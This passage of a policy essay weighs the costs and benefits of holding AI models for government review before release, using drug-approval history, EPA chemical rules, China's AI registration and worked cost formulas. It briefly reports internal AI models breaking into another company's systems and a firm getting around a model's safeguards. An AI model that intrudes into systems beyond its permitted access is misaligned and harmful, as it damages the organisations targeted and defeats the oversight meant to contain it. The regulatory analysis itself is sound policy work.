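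The equation also had no term for anything that might have made drugs harder to invent or sell. Scientists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. After thalidomide, doctors were warier of prescribing new drugs, and companies were warier of risking their reputations on them. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the entire FDA staff had stopped work for a couple of years.

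Other countries did see a decline. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, used Britain to separate the effect of American regulation from everything else. It measured how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes of Britain's decline were equally strong in America, they explain a threefold fall there too, and regulation explains the remaining factor of two. In the paper's fuller statistical models, regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by a similar factor, between 1.8 and 2.3.

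This is better evidence than Peltzman's, though the British data include only two years from before 1962. Grabowski and colleagues also chose assumptions that tend to understate the effect. They blamed none of Britain's decline on regulation, although Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies hoping to sell in America had to meet American rules.

Another objection is that patients could do without most of the missing drugs. The FDA maintained that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that most academic lists of important drugs showed a clear decline, as did at least one earlier FDA list. Peltzman's figures from the medical association give the objection some support. Of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 that he could classify, 16 (20%) seemed ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared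 with nine of 94 (about 10%) from 1964–70. The law may therefore have screened out some poor drugs, but most of the earlier drugs were useful, and removing only that fifth would have left far more than 16 new drugs a year.

Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, doubted that sales could measure health, because worthless patent medicines had often sold extremely well. Overall, there is strong evidence that the amendments made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but the estimate of a 5–10% tax assumes they caused the entire decline.

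Even a perfect version of that estimate would be a poor guide to the harm a queue does. The FDA's average approval time rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the rough data Grabowski and colleagues used. But the amendments also made companies run far more trials. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. Peltzman's missing drugs include many that companies never developed because the required proof would have cost too much. An AI review office that runs its own tests doesn't put that expense on the developer, so most of the harm from any slowness would come from the wait itself.

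### The drug lag today

The British lead lasted well into the 1980s. From 1977 to 1987 Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the United States 41, according to *The drug lag*, an update of the earlier comparisons. When Britain introduced a drug first and the United States followed, the gap averaged five years.

American patients are now more often the first to get new drugs. In 2024 the FDA took a median of 356 days to approve a new drug and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) took 430, according to figures from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Japan's agency was the fastest, at 290 days. Companies submitted at least half of the new drugs to the FDA before submitting them to any other agency in the comparison.

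The United States caught up while keeping default-deny, so that rule alone doesn't make a lag of several years inevitable. The agency's resources and procedures matter too, and since 1992 it has been able to charge companies fees that help pay for reviewers.

Comparing approvals can overstate how much the present gap matters to patients. CRA, a consultancy, found that 193 of the 526 medicines the FDA approved between 2016 and 2025 (37%) had no EMA approval, mainly because companies had not applied. Faster European reviewers would therefore have made little difference. A *Health Affairs* study, reported by Craven (2026), found that companies submit cancer drugs, and drugs of moderate or high therapeutic value, to the major regulators at similar rates. The additional drugs submitted to the FDA are more often of low value. Anyone who counts missing products, as Wardell first did, also needs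 to estimate how much each one would have helped.

### AI models that reached Europe late

The closest AI equivalent of Wardell's comparison is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers checked whether 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU and the UK as soon as the United States. They found that 11% of the releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

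This made 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three have no clear explanation.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly where developers trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more regulatory obstacles than those that handle only text. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between their rates probably comes from how regulators applied them. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how those rules applied to language models.

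The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but there was little chance for it to do so during the period studied. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of that period, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end.

Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model of the day, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The UK never had to wait for a model that ranked first. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European developers could build applications on the model from the start. Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached either market late, although developers gave several others only to selected organisations.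 GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

A planner cannot use these figures to estimate what a review queue would cost. Neither the EU nor the UK makes developers wait for approval of a model, so none of the 68 cases involved such a queue. The researchers also measured each delay from the American release date. If a reviewer in Washington held a model back worldwide for two months, Europe would get it on the same day as America and the dataset would record no delay. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-5.6 came too late for the dataset, but it shows that such holds can happen.

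Every release also counts equally in the percentages, so a leading model that arrives a week late counts as much as a minor one that never arrives. To compare those two cases, a planner would need to know how long people waited and what they used in the meantime.

### A formula for the cost of holding a model

Gieringer used a simple method to estimate how many deaths slow drug approval causes. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year results in 1,000 deaths. He then applied this to all new drugs together. He estimated that the drugs introduced after 1950 had lowered the American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people by 1977, or by roughly two to four more each year. If the United States had always been one year behind, it would therefore have had roughly two to four additional deaths per 100,000 people every year, or 37,000 to 76,000 deaths in a decade.

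The same reasoning works for an AI model, with money in place of lives. The expected cost of holding a model, *C*, is

*C* = *p* × *b* × *w*

Here *p* is the chance that a perfect review would have cleared the model. The weekly benefit, *b*, is what the model would add beyond the best available substitute, minus any harm it would do. The number of weeks the review delays the release is *w*.

The delay can be shorter than the time the model spends in review. If a developer submits a model four weeks before it could otherwise launch, a four-week review causes no delay, and a 17.3-week review delays the launch by 13.3 weeks. The formula includes the chance of clearance because the public loses nothing when a reviewer holds a model that should be stopped.

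The weekly benefit is by far the hardest to estimate. A delay destroys some benefits and only postpones others. Suppose a company wants a model to translate an archive, and the translation is worth $100 million to it. If the model comes four weeks late, the company still gets its translation, and at 5% annual interest the wait costs it about $400,000. But if a hospital would have used the model to read scans, some patients whose illness it would have caught in those four weeks will be beyond treatment by the time it arrives. The planner should count the full value of the missed diagnoses but only the interest on the archive.

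A late release may also make no difference to people who weren't ready to use the model. Gieringer warned that his method could overstate the harm from delay for this reason. Doctors rarely used drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first ones were approved, so an earlier approval might not have saved many lives at first. Similarly, a bank that will not install any new software until January loses nothing if a model comes out in November instead of October.

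Accountants can measure the developer's lost revenue, but it can overstate or understate *b*. It may overstate *b* because most of that revenue may come at the expense of other products. Peltzman found that when a new drug came out, about 86% of its sales replaced sales of older drugs in the same category. If customers would have switched from an older model to the new one, a delay leaves them with the older model, so they lose only the improvement. Revenue can also understate *b*, because many users would pay far more for a model than it costs them, and people who use a free version bring in no subscription revenue. Revenue also includes subscriptions from fraudsters, whose use of the model should be counted as a harm.

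### The cost at the invented office

Suppose a developer submits a model to the hypothetical office and could release it immediately without the review. The model would bring $50 million more net benefit a week than the best substitute on the market, and a perfect review would have a 90% chance of clearing it. Each week of delay then has an expected cost of 0.9 × $50 million, or $45 million.

If the team is free and takes its usual four weeks, the delay costs $180 million. At the average delay of 17.3 weeks, it costs about $780 million. The review accounts for $180 million in both cases, so the other $600 million is the cost of waiting for the team. Hiring a second team would cut that wait from 13.3 weeks to 0.7 and save about $570 million on this one model.

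These figures are much lower if a rival has already released a model that is nearly as good. If the rival's model provides 90% of the improvement the held model would have brought, the held model would add only $5 million a week, and each week of delay would cost a tenth as much. If the rival's model comes out four weeks into the delay, each week costs the full amount until then and a tenth of it afterwards.

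| What else is on sale | Expected cost of a 4-week delay | Expected cost of a 17.3-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing close to the held model | $180 million | $780 million |
| A near-equal model from the start | $18 million | $78 million |
| A near-equal model after 4 weeks | $180 million | $240 million |

The developer's own loss may move in the opposite direction from the public's. Customers waiting for the new model may well buy it when it arrives if it has no rival, but some will sign with a competitor and never come back if a near-equal model is already on sale. A developer may therefore complain most about a delay when the public is losing least from it, so the strength of its complaints would be a poor measure of the public's loss.

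A substitute reduces the loss from a delay only if people would use it. Gieringer's most striking example was timolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in November 1981 for preventing second heart attacks. According to the agency's figures, it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer dated the first evidence for drugs of this type to 1974 and estimated that the seven-year delay had led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. But propranolol, a drug of the same type, was already on sale in the United States, and doctors could legally have prescribed it for the same purpose. Gieringer acknowledged this in a footnote but replied that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved. If half of them had done so, and propranolol worked as well as timolol, his estimate would be double the actual loss.

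The rival's model must also be outside the queue. If the office is holding both models, customers can't buy either, so the planner can't treat one as a substitute that lowers the cost of delaying the other. The planner also shouldn't count $50 million a week for each, because once customers have one model, the other adds little. For the same reason, multiplying the $570 million saving by ten submissions a year would overstate the value of a second team if several of those models did much the same job.

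The $50 million figure is an assumption. If the true figure is $5 million or $500 million, every cost in the table changes by a factor of ten. Peltzman had two decades of sales data and still asked readers to treat his results as rough orders of magnitude. A planner for AI would do better to try low, middle and high values for *b* and see whether the decision changes.

### When waiting gives defenders time

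A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. If attackers already have a similarly capable model, each week that defenders go without one prolongs their exposure. Getting the model later seldom reverses the resulting losses, because a company can't take back data that thieves have already copied.

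If attackers have nothing comparable, a hold keeps the model from them too, and defenders can use the time to repair their systems. The planner should subtract the damage these repairs prevent after the release, *h*, from the cost of delay. The net cost of the hold is then *p* × *b* × *w* − *h*.

The first weeks of preparation usually prevent the most damage, since sensible defenders start with the flaws that are most dangerous and easiest to fix. Suppose that releasing the model at the invented office immediately would cause an expected $400 million of damage through unrepaired flaws, in addition to any harm already counted in *b*, and that each week of preparation removes a quarter of the remaining danger. The first week then prevents $100 million of damage, the second $75 million, the third $56 million and the fourth $42 million. Since each week of delay costs $45 million, the first three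 weeks are worth the wait, but the fourth is not quite worth it.

On these figures, a four-week hold would still leave the public about $93 million better off than an immediate release. A 17.3-week hold would leave it about $383 million worse off, because by then the preparation would have prevented nearly all of the $400 million, while the cost of delay would have risen to $780 million.

This calculation assumes that defenders know what to repair. For most of a 17.3-week hold, the hypothetical office has not begun testing the model. Unless the developer shares the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, defenders may learn little during that time, and the office will have delayed release for weeks that nobody could use to prepare.

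It also assumes that attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that holding back a proprietary model works only until openly available models, which people can run without safeguards, catch up. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from Stanford University, the success rate of AI agents rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. If someone published the weights of an equally capable model in the sixth week of a 17.3-week hold, attackers could start using it at once, while defenders who depended on the held model would still have to wait more than eleven weeks.

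## Choosing whether models are held or released by default

Holding a model for review is worthwhile if the review prevents more harm than the delay costs. A review office can express both in money and hold the model if

*q* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *w*

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents. *q* is the chance that the model would do serious harm if the developer released it untested, *r* is the chance that the review finds the problem and the developer fixes it, and *H* is the size of the harm. On the right, *c* is the weekly cost of delay and *w* is again the number of weeks of delay.

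Suppose a model at the invented office has a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, perhaps by helping criminals break into banks, and a review has a 40% chance of catching and fixing the flaw. The review then prevents an expected $200 million of damage (0.005 × 0.4 × $100 billion). If each week of delay costs $50 million, a four-week hold breaks even. A 17.3-week hold, the average when one team receives ten models a year, costs $865 million, more than four times the expected damage it prevents.

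Only the queue differs between these two cases. A government that requires developers to wait for review before it has hired enough evaluators may therefore do harm with a rule that would have been reasonable a few years later. With the other figures unchanged, the next table shows how likely serious harm must be to justify a hold.

| Situation at the invented office | Average hold | Cost of the hold | Chance of serious harm at which it breaks even |
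|---|---|---|---|
| A team is free | 4 weeks | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Two teams, 10 models a year | 4.7 weeks | $235 million | 0.6% |
| One team, 10 models a year | 17.3 weeks | $865 million | 2.2% |
| One team, 12 models a year | 52 weeks | $2.6 billion | 6.5% |

Early submission helps too. If the developer submits the model four weeks ahead, the 4.7-week hold shrinks to 0.7 weeks and costs $35 million, so it is clearly worthwhile.

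Shorter reviews reduce *w* but probably also reduce *r*. With one team and ten models a year, cutting the average review from four weeks to two would shorten the average hold to 3.25 weeks, which would cost about $163 million. The hold would then pay for itself only if the shorter review still had at least a 33% chance of catching and fixing the flaw. That chance depends on how soon evaluators usually find serious problems, and nobody has published good data on that.

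Legislators choose a default before anyone has tested a particular model, so *q* has to describe a whole class of models. A rule that covers only the most capable ones has a higher *q* and a shorter queue. If only six of the ten models had to wait for review, the average hold would last 7.4 weeks and break even at a 0.9% chance of harm.

### When the developer can switch the model off

These calculations assume that review after release comes too late to prevent any harm. That is roughly true of published weights, which nobody can recall. But a developer can release a hosted model during the review and withdraw or repair it if the office finds a problem, so holding that model prevents only the harm that would have happened before the review ended.

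Suppose people use each model for two years, and the harm is equally likely to come in any week. A four-week hold on a hosted model then prevents 4/104 of the $200 million in harm, or about $8 million, at a cost of $200 million. A 17.3-week hold prevents $33 million at a cost of $865 million. Both the benefit and the cost grow in proportion to the length of the hold, so shortening the hold by hiring more evaluators would not make it worthwhile. More evaluators would still make release safer, because the office would find the flaw sooner.

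Attackers may strike early, before defenders have made repairs. If half of the risk fell in the first four weeks, a four-week hold would prevent $100 million of expected harm, which is still only half of what the hold would cost. The hold would break even if the chance of serious harm were 1% instead of 0.5%.

The argument for releasing hosted models first also assumes that somebody will act on a bad result. The US government has shown that it can act fast. On 12 June 2026, after another company had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended the model worldwide (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). But officials may hesitate to suspend a model once customers depend on it. If there were only an even chance that anyone would act after release, a four-week hold on a hosted model would prevent about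 $104 million of harm instead of $8 million.

On these figures, an office with an evaluation team available should release hosted models by default and could reasonably hold published weights. Releasing a model only to selected users is a middle option. With a 17-week queue, even holding published weights fails the test unless they are much more dangerous than the example assumes.

### Why one threshold does not suit every drug

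Researchers have done the same calculation for drug approval. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% risk that a useless drug will look effective in a trial by luck. A looser threshold would let through more useless drugs but reject fewer good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do patients the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases.

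An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method, which they call Bayesian decision analysis. They first rate the harm from each error on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, a harm they rate at 0.07 per patient, based on national data on harm from medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease, so the harm per patient is the severity of the disease with existing treatments. They estimate severity by adding the year's deaths to the years people lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

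The method also counts the loss from delay. Each additional patient in each group of a trial postpones the drug for everyone, which adds 0.004% of the loss from rejecting a good drug outright. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group therefore adds 4% of that loss. The method assumes that half of all candidate drugs work, and searches for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected loss.

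| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. Regulators should therefore run a smaller trial and accept a risk of more than one in four that a useless drug passes. Prostate cancer is much less severe on average, so the usual 2.5% limit on that risk is too lenient. The 2019 version puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 figures, the best limit is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, so for most of them the standard errs towards rejecting good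 drugs.

The exact percentages depend on rough inputs, such as a single figure for the side effects of every drug. But it is hard to dispute that the right standard depends on what people have to live with while they wait. By the same reasoning, an AI office should be quicker to release a model that can repair software flaws no existing tool can find than to release one that writes slightly better emails.

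The comparison is limited because the two cases differ in who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug bears the risk and receives any benefit, but when a hospital's computers fail because a criminal used a new model, the patients may never have used the model. This weakens the argument for a lenient threshold, even if the people who want the model need it badly.

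AI reviewers also lack an equivalent of the assumption that half of all candidates work. The FDA's recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats such starting estimates as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026). An AI office could likewise base its starting estimate on a developer's earlier models, but they would be a poor guide when a new model can do something none of them could.

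### Who gets the blame

Officials are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. When an approved drug injures people, doctors report the injuries, newspapers print the victims' names and Congress holds hearings. When a patient dies while a good drug is still under review, the family usually can't know that the drug would have saved him. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the US market, and it is hard to think of an FDA reviewer who became famous for approving a drug quickly.

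People harmed by false holds sometimes organise. In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew that they were ill, which drugs they wanted and that they had little time. Most people who would benefit from an unreleased AI model do not know what they need or how urgently they need it.

Suppose an official at the invented office expects so much blame for a false clearance that she treats the harm as five times its real size. She would then be willing to hold the model for up to 20 weeks, although holding it for more than four weeks is a net loss to the public. She would therefore accept the 17.3-week queue, at a net cost to the public of $665 million.

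A developer tends to err in the other direction. As Salvador argues in *Certified Safe* (2024), it collects much of the reward for releasing a model, while strangers bear most of the harm. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid for all the damage. If the developer expected to pay for a tenth of the harm and lost $50 million for each week of delay, it would choose to wait less than three days. Competition adds to the pressure to release. Salvador cites a report that OpenAI pushed its safety team to rush tests in 2024 to meet a launch date.

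It's unclear whether an AI review office would face stronger pressure to hold models or to release them. An AI developer is rich, knows exactly which product the office is holding and can call the White House, so officials will hear about it when they wrongly hold a model. They will hear less about the losses that holds cause small businesses or patients. An office could partly correct for this by publishing the estimated losses from each hold alongside its findings, so that the people who judge its performance see the harm from wrongful holds as well as wrongful releases.

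### When nobody can estimate the odds

Some harms that reviewers worry about, such as a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help, are far larger than $100 billion. Suppose the harm would be $10 trillion, with the other figures unchanged. If the chance of it is one in 1,000, the review prevents an expected $4 billion of harm, which is far more than even a 17.3-week hold costs. If the chance is one in 100,000, the review prevents an expected $40 million, which is less than the cost of a one-week hold.

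Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a new kind of model. Regulators in other fields do work with numbers this small. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001. Rocket engineers can calculate that figure from the weight of the debris and the number of people below, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to calculate risk. Salvador quotes *An FDA for AI?* (2024), in which Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell contrast AI with the "large samples and well-defined risks" for which approval regulation was designed.

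Officials can work out the chance of harm at which a hold breaks even, then ask whether they are confident that the true chance is lower. This is easier than estimating the chance itself. For a harm of $10 trillion, a 17.3-week hold breaks even at a chance of about one in 4,600, and a four-week hold at one in 20,000. If experts can't rule out a chance as high as one in 4,600, that supports a hold. But someone can always imagine a harm big enough to justify holding any model, so the office should at least demand a plausible account of how the model would cause it.

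The other unknown is *r*. If evaluators have no test for a particular danger, they have almost no chance of catching it, and waiting for their verdict prevents very little harm. Salvador considers writing a list of requirements that would together show a model to be safe one of the hardest unsolved problems, partly because regulators tend to assume that the worst future harm will resemble past ones. People who think a danger is both catastrophic and untestable have an argument for a moratorium until tests exist, and a faster review office would do little to shorten it.

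Averages are also a weaker guide when a disaster could happen only once. An insurer that loses $10 billion in a bad year can make it back in good ones, but a society may not recover from a large enough catastrophe. This gives some reason to hold a model even when releasing it looks slightly better on average, though the numbers can't determine how much extra caution is right.

### New chemicals in the United States

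Congress changed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Under the earlier law, a company notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and could start after 90 days if the agency did nothing. EPA dropped the case if it knew too little about a chemical to judge it. The Lautenberg Act requires EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before a company may manufacture it. The act took effect when President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

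EPA had 334 cases open at that moment, according to its *Day 90 Report* (2016). It treated them all as new submissions and restarted the 90-day clock. By 19 September it had cleared 22 chemicals and rejected 13 notices as incomplete or invalid, and companies had withdrawn another eight. The companies behind the remaining 291 all asked EPA to suspend the clock, and EPA agreed, so the deadline did not technically pass. The agency expected the workload to even out after this first wave.

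Of the new chemical reviews that EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, typically fewer than 10% were finished within 90 days, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers and wants faster reviews, counted 446 chemicals under review in January 2026, 409 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year.

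Little's law gives a rough estimate of the wait. EPA received 192 notices in the 2024 fiscal year. If it received and finished about that many every year, with 446 always open, the average chemical would spend about 2.3 years under review (446 / 192). EPA isn't responsible for all of that time, because companies spend some of it running tests or negotiating conditions.

EPA told GAO that the new requirement had greatly increased its work and blamed the missed deadlines on a lack of staff and money. GAO put more weight on management and the lack of a standard review process, as Borst (2025) reported in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*. EPA's inspector general also found that the agency had too few reviewers, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The two explanations are compatible, since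 Congress added a task to every case without making sure the agency had the people or procedures for it.

The stricter law changed decisions. By September 2016 EPA had provisionally decided to restrict 199 of the 334 chemicals. In 12 of those cases it lacked information, and in 43 the only risk came from foreseeable uses that the company hadn't proposed. Under the old law, EPA would generally have dropped such cases, though it sometimes wrote a separate rule covering the other uses. More than a quarter of the restrictions therefore rested on grounds that the new law had added. How much illness these restrictions have prevented is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether the backlog was worth it.

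GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, too few to represent the industry. Sixteen described delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. That advantage reduces safety if the older chemical is more toxic. Similarly, a hold on a new AI model leaves people using the old one, which may have weaker safeguards.

EPA now faces complaints about both errors. In August 2026 Earthjustice, an environmental law group, announced that two organisations had sued the agency for approving two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Meanwhile EPA was about to lose its authority to charge fees, and congressional committees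 were considering cuts to its budget (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Ten years after the change, the law still requires EPA to make a finding on every chemical, but the agency has no secure funding for this work.

### China's registration of AI services

China already applies default-deny to AI. Since 2023, companies offering a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, points out that these rules serve censorship as well as safety. Reviewers check whether a chatbot will say something politically unacceptable, which is a different question from whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

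According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, China's system began as light registration after launch. Regulators then began to withhold registration until a model satisfied them, which turned the filing into a licence. This shift to default-deny required no legislative vote.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. CAISI completed just over 40 evaluations in about the first 21 months of its agreements with developers. This comparison makes the Chinese system look better than it should, because companies there do much of the testing themselves and the reviews have a different purpose. But the Chinese figures show that a default-deny regime can handle hundreds of products a year if applicants do most of the work.

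Waiting times are less well documented. The regulator's public lists show when it registered each service but not when the company applied, so outsiders can't calculate the average wait. They also can't tell how many applications failed. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The company was presumably still improving the product for some of those five months, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the approval process.

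### The argument over mandatory approval

Salvador has drawn up one of the most detailed plans for default-deny in the United States, modelled on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to begin any training run above a set amount of computing power. While the model was training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The regulator would clear the model for release once it had passed every test.

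The best argument for this plan is that it starts the review early. The regulator would know months ahead what was coming, so less of its work would delay the launch. Salvador expects few applicants because training a leading model costs so much, and he thinks a small expert agency could examine each one closely. He also notes that the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved more drugs, so approval regimes can get faster with practice.

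The expectation of few applicants depends on how much it costs to train a model that needs approval, and that cost is expected to fall. Salvador cites an estimate that a model with the capabilities of one trained at the US government's 2023 reporting threshold would have cost over $150 million to train in 2024 but will cost only $1 million by 2028. Applications will multiply if the regulator keeps the threshold or lowers it to catch cheaper models, but dangerous models will escape review if it raises the threshold. Salvador lists this as one of five problems that need much more work before approval can succeed.

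Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that approval suits AI, but they identify a benefit that the decision rule leaves out. A company that knows it must satisfy a demanding regulator will test more before it applies. It also has a reason to stay honest, because its future profits depend on getting its next product approved. Suppose the prospect of review led developers to halve the chance of serious harm in the invented office's example. That would prevent $250 million of expected harm, and the review itself would prevent another $100 million. A hold would then be worthwhile for up to seven weeks instead of four. Fines for releasing a dangerous model might have a similar effect without a hold, so the argument supports default-deny only if developers fear a refusal more than a fine.

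Sexton, of the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that vetting should be mandatory because the White House already decides which models reach the public. He writes that the Fable 5 directive did not follow a systematic evaluation, and that the administration took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton argues that a law with published standards would at least treat developers alike. He wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible, and he wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year. He concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act and that a future president could abuse the power to block releases.

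That abuse is the main objection of Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Loesel argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand almost anything. It might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The decision rule doesn't account for this harm, which could be large even if every review finishes on time. Carvao's suggested protections, including a narrow definition of the models covered, rights of appeal and time limits, would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

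Sexton and Loesel both object to unexplained political control over releases. The Fable 5 episode supports Sexton's view that officials don't need a licensing law to exercise that control. But a licensing law restrains officials only if it clearly specifies what a developer must show, and Salvador's own account suggests that nobody can yet write those requirements well. A vague law could leave the White House with its current discretion and a firmer legal basis for using it.

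Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser, would keep testing voluntary. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the president has legal authority to require it. They propose that developers give CAISI new models two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious hacking threat, the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Developers would agree because no company wants to have skipped the test before a wave of attacks. The plan's strength is that defenders can act on a warning from partial results, without a final verdict.

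The plan's weakness is limited evaluation capacity. A hypothetical office with one team and ten models to review a year would finish only about one review in six within three weeks of submission. A voluntary window would usually close before the office finished its review, and often before it started. The plan would work much better with evaluators on standby.

Ball's position had hardened by the summer. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports his argument that supposedly voluntary testing had become an approval regime whose requirements no developer knew. He now wants the government to regulate companies instead of individual models, with certified auditors checking whether a developer follows its own published safety plan. That would avoid a queue of models at every launch, though such audits don't replace model testing.

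Part of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. CEPA's *AI Vetting*, which also favours voluntary procedures, argues that much of the discussion exaggerates the dangers of AI. If the chance of serious harm in the worked example were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, holding the model would be worthwhile for less than three days, and the argument about queues would hardly matter. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would hold the same model for 40 weeks.

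### Risk before the model is released

A hold on release does not stop a developer from using the model internally. Engineers may give it access to the company's code and computers long before the public sees it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were internal, so keeping them from customers would not have prevented the break-in. Thieves can also steal a model's weights while it waits for review.

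The decision rule should therefore count only the harm that depends on release. If 30% of the expected harm in the worked example came from internal use or theft, a hold would prevent $140 million instead of $200 million and would break even at 2.8 weeks. A long hold could even increase the danger if the developer used the model more internally during the wait.

Salvador's proposal to require permission before training partly addresses this problem. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) likewise suggest in *Frontier AI Regulation* that licensing a model's release may be inadequate unless its development is licensed too. At an early check, a regulator can require better security and limits on internal use, but it would struggle to enforce those limits. Salvador considers secret internal use one of the hardest violations to detect and proposes protecting employees who report it.

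Early checks also use the same scarce evaluators. Even one extra week per model would leave the hypothetical office's single team barely able to keep up with ten models a year, which would make holding models even harder to justify.

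## Setting deadlines for reviews

In the worked example, the public lost more from holding a model for over four weeks than it gained in prevented harm. A deadline is the usual way to limit a hold, and it gives the developer a date to plan around. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. Whoever sets a deadline has to decide how long the reviewer gets, when the clock starts, what can stop it, and what happens to the model if time runs out.

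### How long the reviewer gets

A four-week deadline would keep the cost of delay within that limit, but four weeks is only the average length of a review at the invented office, and some take much longer. Under the same assumptions as before, a team that could start each review as soon as a model was submitted would need a deadline of about nine weeks to finish 90% of reviews on time. With ten models a year, the office would need a deadline of about 11 weeks from submission if it had two teams, and about 40 weeks if it had one.

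If legislators set a four-week deadline anyway, about four in five models at the one-team office would reach it without a verdict. Most outcomes would then depend on the rule for missed deadlines instead of the evaluators' verdicts.

The 90% target comes from drug approval. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, according to its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. This lets staff take longer over a few hard cases while the agency still meets its goal. An AI office that reviews ten models a year could likewise miss one deadline and still meet a 90% target.

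### When the clock starts

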